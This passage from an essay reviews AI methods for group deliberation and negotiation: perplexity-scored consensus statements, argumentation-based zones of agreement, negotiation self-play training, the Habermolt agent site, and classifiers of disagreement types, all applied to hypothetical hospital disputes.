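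The single-statement tests used three questions from the Habermas Machine experiments and scored each statement by its perplexity for the model standing in for the least satisfied member. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, with 1 meaning that it predicts every token with certainty. The average was 2.87 for beam search, 4.18 for the look-ahead method, 6.35 for choosing the best of four complete drafts, 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine on the same small model, and 15.69 for the original machine's statements.

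These scores favor the new methods, which search for exactly what the scores measure. In another experiment, Blair and Larson had GPT-4.1 rank the statements from six methods on each member's behalf, and recorded the worst rank each statement received. Beam search averaged 5.07, barely better than the Habermas Machine's 5.40. Writing 50 complete drafts and keeping the one with the best perplexity score did much better, at 3.33.

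Low perplexity can be misleading because a short, fluent sentence may be easy for a stand-in to predict even when the person it represents would reject it. When five people discussed whether we live in a golden age of democracy, two said yes, but beam search produced a statement that begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". Blair and Larson recommend treating the output as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision.

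### Adding up the arguments

A negotiator may want to know which agreements are possible before anyone writes a statement. In *Argumentation for Common Ground*, Cavatorta and Rago (2026) try to work this out from people's reasons. They treat an agreement as a set of clauses and draw a graph for each person. In the graph, the person's reasons support or attack their position on each clause, and these positions support or attack each possible agreement. Leaving out a clause the person favours counts against an agreement, and leaving out one they oppose counts in its favour.

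They then merge the graphs, keeping each person's reasons separate. If E is the total strength of the support for an agreement minus the total strength of the attacks on it, the agreement's strength is

0.5 + 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²)

when E is positive, and 0.5 minus the same fraction when E is negative. The zone of possible agreement consists of everything that scores above 0.5.

In the earlier package of frank answers and palliative consultations, suppose the supporters of frank answers favour them with a strength of 0.8 and oppose the consultations with a strength of 0.2, while the objectors favour the consultations with a strength of 0.8 and oppose frank answers with a strength of 0.5.

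| Agreement | Support minus attacks | Strength | In the zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clauses | 0.9 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Consultations only | 0.3 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Frank answers only | −0.3 | 0.46 | No |
| Neither clause | −0.9 | 0.28 | No |

The method finds the package, which was neither camp's first choice. But the zone also includes consultations alone, the worst outcome for the supporters of frank answers. The same happens in Cavatorta and Rago's own example, where an Israeli wants Palestinians to recognise Israel and opposes a freeze on settlements, and a Palestinian takes the opposite view on both. The zone includes recognition with a freeze, but also recognition without one, which the Palestinian ranks last.

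This happens because the formula adds the two sides' strengths, so a strong argument on one side can outweigh the other side's refusal. Despite its name, the zone is closer to the utilitarian sum than to a bargain. Cavatorta and Rago mention a variant that accepts only improvements on the status quo. If that variant required an improvement for each side, only the package would remain.

If two people disagree about every clause and their positions are equally strong, every agreement scores 0.5 and the zone is empty. That is correct, but only because the strengths are equal. If one person favours a single clause with a strength of 0.8 and the other opposes it with 0.7, adopting the clause scores 0.505 and enters the zone, though they still disagree completely. Anyone could get the same advantage by exaggerating. Cavatorta and Rago recognise this risk and assume that people report their opinions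 truthfully.

Cavatorta and Rago tested the method on 64 possible peace agreements that 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians had ranked in an earlier survey. The method's ranking correlated with the survey's at 0.448. It placed 63 of the 64 agreements above the status quo, compared with 56 in the survey. The survey hadn't recorded anyone's reasons, so Cavatorta and Rago estimated support for each clause directly, and the test provides little evidence about whether mapping the reasons helps.

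### Letting models do the talking

Anantaprayoon and colleagues train a language model by having it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that minimises cost and another that maximises quality. The model and its copy each play one persona from a pair and negotiate for up to seven rounds. GPT-4o-mini checks whether they have agreed on a concrete plan and scores the plan from 0 to 5. A negotiation that ends without agreement scores 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the dialogue that led to high scores.

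The researchers used GPT-5.2 to compare how well different models resolved 100 new conflicts. The trained model won 63.0% of comparisons with the original when the models sampled their words with some randomness, and 57.1% when they always chose the most likely word, though the second figure varied a lot between runs. A model trained towards the same general objective without negotiating did worse than the original, so practice in negotiation seems to help. The trained model also reached agreement sooner. When the models always chose the most likely word, it took 1.60 rounds on average, compared with 2.13 for the original.

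Faster agreement isn't necessarily better, as Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model recommends guiding the client to confess to the authorities voluntarily. This satisfies both confidentiality and justice if the client agrees, but if he refuses, the therapist still has to choose between them. Training that doesn't reward a model for reporting an impasse may teach it to overlook the possibility of refusal. Models wrote the dilemmas, played the parties and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that real opponents would accept the plans.

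On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents deliberate on behalf of real people. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and then joins discussions without her. The agent writes an opinion for her, can propose a group statement, and ranks the statements all the agents have proposed. The site applies the Schulze rule to these rankings to choose the winning statement. The user can correct anything her agent has written. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

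The agents tended to sound alike. On a measure where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, though the second figure comes from only 33 opinions. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own system ever revised one.

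Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement, with two models as judges. Both judges rated the statements from the site's own method the most representative, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements produced by a single request to a language model to "be specific" scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated these much less representative and the other only slightly less, so it is hard to say how much agreement a group must give up to get a usable text.

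At the hospital, an agent that knew a nurse's views could alert her when a discussion touched on them. But if the agent used old notes to write her opinion on assisted dying, the network would have only a prediction of her consent, and she probably wouldn't check it.

### Discuss, bargain, then vote

A simpler combination uses the methods in separate stages. The parties first discuss the facts and identify their disagreements. They then bargain over anything they can divide, and use a vote, a veto or separate settings for the moral questions that remain.

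In Dispute A, discussion could make the bargain better for both clinics. Suppose the rural clinic explains that each of the 20 Friday hours is worth 1.5 units to it, as in the earlier example of the village bus. If the hours in its fallback are on other days, the Nash solution now gives it 35 hours, including all the Friday hours, worth 45 units. The urban clinic gets 65 hours, worth 130 units. The old division gave them 40 and 120 units, so both gain from a fact that the original calculation left out.

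In Dispute B, discussion might establish whether patients take a plain answer as encouragement. The network could then put the moral question to a vote, or use the proportional veto core to protect the objectors more than majority rule would. It could also let each patient choose whether the assistant may discuss assisted dying with her. That would suit patients who disagree with one another, but it wouldn't satisfy a nurse who objects to what the hospital tells other people. The network would also still need a default for patients who never choose.

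An experiment gives this sequence some support. In *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution*, Druckman, Broome and Korper (1988) compared three ways of preparing pairs to negotiate issues that involved both interests and values. One group first worked on understanding each other's values, a second concentrated on their interests separately from their values, and a third had interests that derived directly from values the preparation hadn't addressed. The first two groups settled more issues and saw the negotiating climate more favourably than the third. Pairs who began with values were also more cooperative than pairs who began with interests.

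Talking about values first can help, but keeping them out of the bargain also worked. When talking about values does help, the exchange of arguments may have little to do with it. In a follow-up with the same main title, Druckman and Broome (1991) suggest that the exercise on values may have worked because the negotiators came to know and like each other better. If that is right, a private exchange of texts with an AI mediator could lose much of the benefit, and the clinics might do better to spend time together first, for example over lunch.

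Separating the issues can also prevent a trade. The objectors might accept frank answers in return for palliative consultations. If the network sent the consultations to bargaining because they use staff time, and sent frank answers to a vote, neither side could offer the exchange. The parties should therefore have a chance to propose packages before the network sorts the issues.

### Who decides what kind of dispute it is?

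Someone has to decide which disputes are conflicts of interest and which are moral disagreements, and the parties have a lot to gain from influencing that decision. Suppose the urban clinic employs 60% of the staff. If the network treats Dispute A as a conflict of interest, the original Nash division gives the urban clinic 60 hours. If the clinic persuades the network that the dispute is about the moral principle of doing the most good per hour, the matter goes to a vote, which could give it all 100. Elster observed that groups tend to present their interests as impartial values, so the clinic would probably try to persuade the network of this.

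Parties can also have the opposite incentive. The objectors in Dispute B would probably lose a vote, but they have a veto in a bargain with referral as the fallback, so they would benefit from describing the dispute as one about their working conditions.

They would be partly right, because many disputes involve both values and interests, and Druckman and Zechmeister proposed that a disagreement about values can intensify a conflict of interest. If 40 patients a week ask about assisted dying and each referral takes a clinician 15 minutes, the objectors' preferred policy uses ten hours of staff time a week. If nurses who object don't take these conversations, their colleagues have to, so the staff could still argue about the rota even if they agreed completely about conscience.

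Language models can separate some of the different kinds of disagreement in a debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI. Two models independently broke each argument into its premises, and a third combined their results. The system then sorted disagreements by whether they concerned current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or evaluations, and looked for the root disagreements that would remain if the speakers settled the others.

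About two-thirds of the root disagreements over whether AI threatens human survival concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned evaluations. A single dispute often involved both kinds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed on two causal questions: whether the gains would be widely shared and whether the disruption would correct itself. They also disagreed on whether the transition was desirable on balance and whether it called for urgent action. A network that classified each premise separately in this way could send the causal questions to researchers and the other two to a vote.

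Other classifiers are cruder. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) describes one that gives each online post a single label, depending on whether its main claim is one of fact, value or policy. *TruthSplit* (2026) uses a model to distinguish conflicts of value from differences in definitions, assumptions and priorities.

None of these systems has a category for interests. If the rural clinic argued that distance should never decide who sees a specialist, Koçak and colleagues' method would presumably record an evaluation whether the clinic believed the principle or just wanted the hours. They don't try to explain why speakers make their arguments, which is reasonable for a study of public debate, but the hospital most needs to know the speakers' motives. Speakers also left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no reservations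 about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check didn't cover how the disagreements were sorted.

People aren't obviously better at this, at least when they are parties to the dispute. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier research in which negotiators who were acting on values saw a clash of values even when the two sides' values were quite compatible. In their own experiment, negotiators acting on values also showed less respect for the other side as people of equal worth, unless they had first read advice to be collaborative and curious. So if the network wrongly told the clinics that they had a conflict of values, they might become less willing to settle a quarrel about hours.

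Researchers could test classifiers on cases where they know the answer. They could pay some participants according to how many hours their clinic received and tell them to argue only from principle. Other participants would argue for principles they had stated before learning which clinic they represented. People and models would then classify the participants by group, based on what each had written. The network could also ask each party whether it would still object if there were twice as many hours. A conflict of interest should shrink when hours are less scarce, though a party that understood the purpose of the question could lie.

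It might be safer to sort disputes by what a settlement would divide, and not by the parties' motives. Anything the network can count in hours or money would go to bargaining, however the parties argued for it. The urban clinic would then gain nothing by calling its claim a principle. But some claims about hours, such as a rule that every emergency patient sees a specialist within a day, deserve more protection than a bargain gives them. The network could vote on such minimum standards before bargaining starts, but each clinic would then support the standards that brought it the most hours. Requiring both clinics to approve every standard would prevent that, but would also let either clinic block a standard that patients badly needed.
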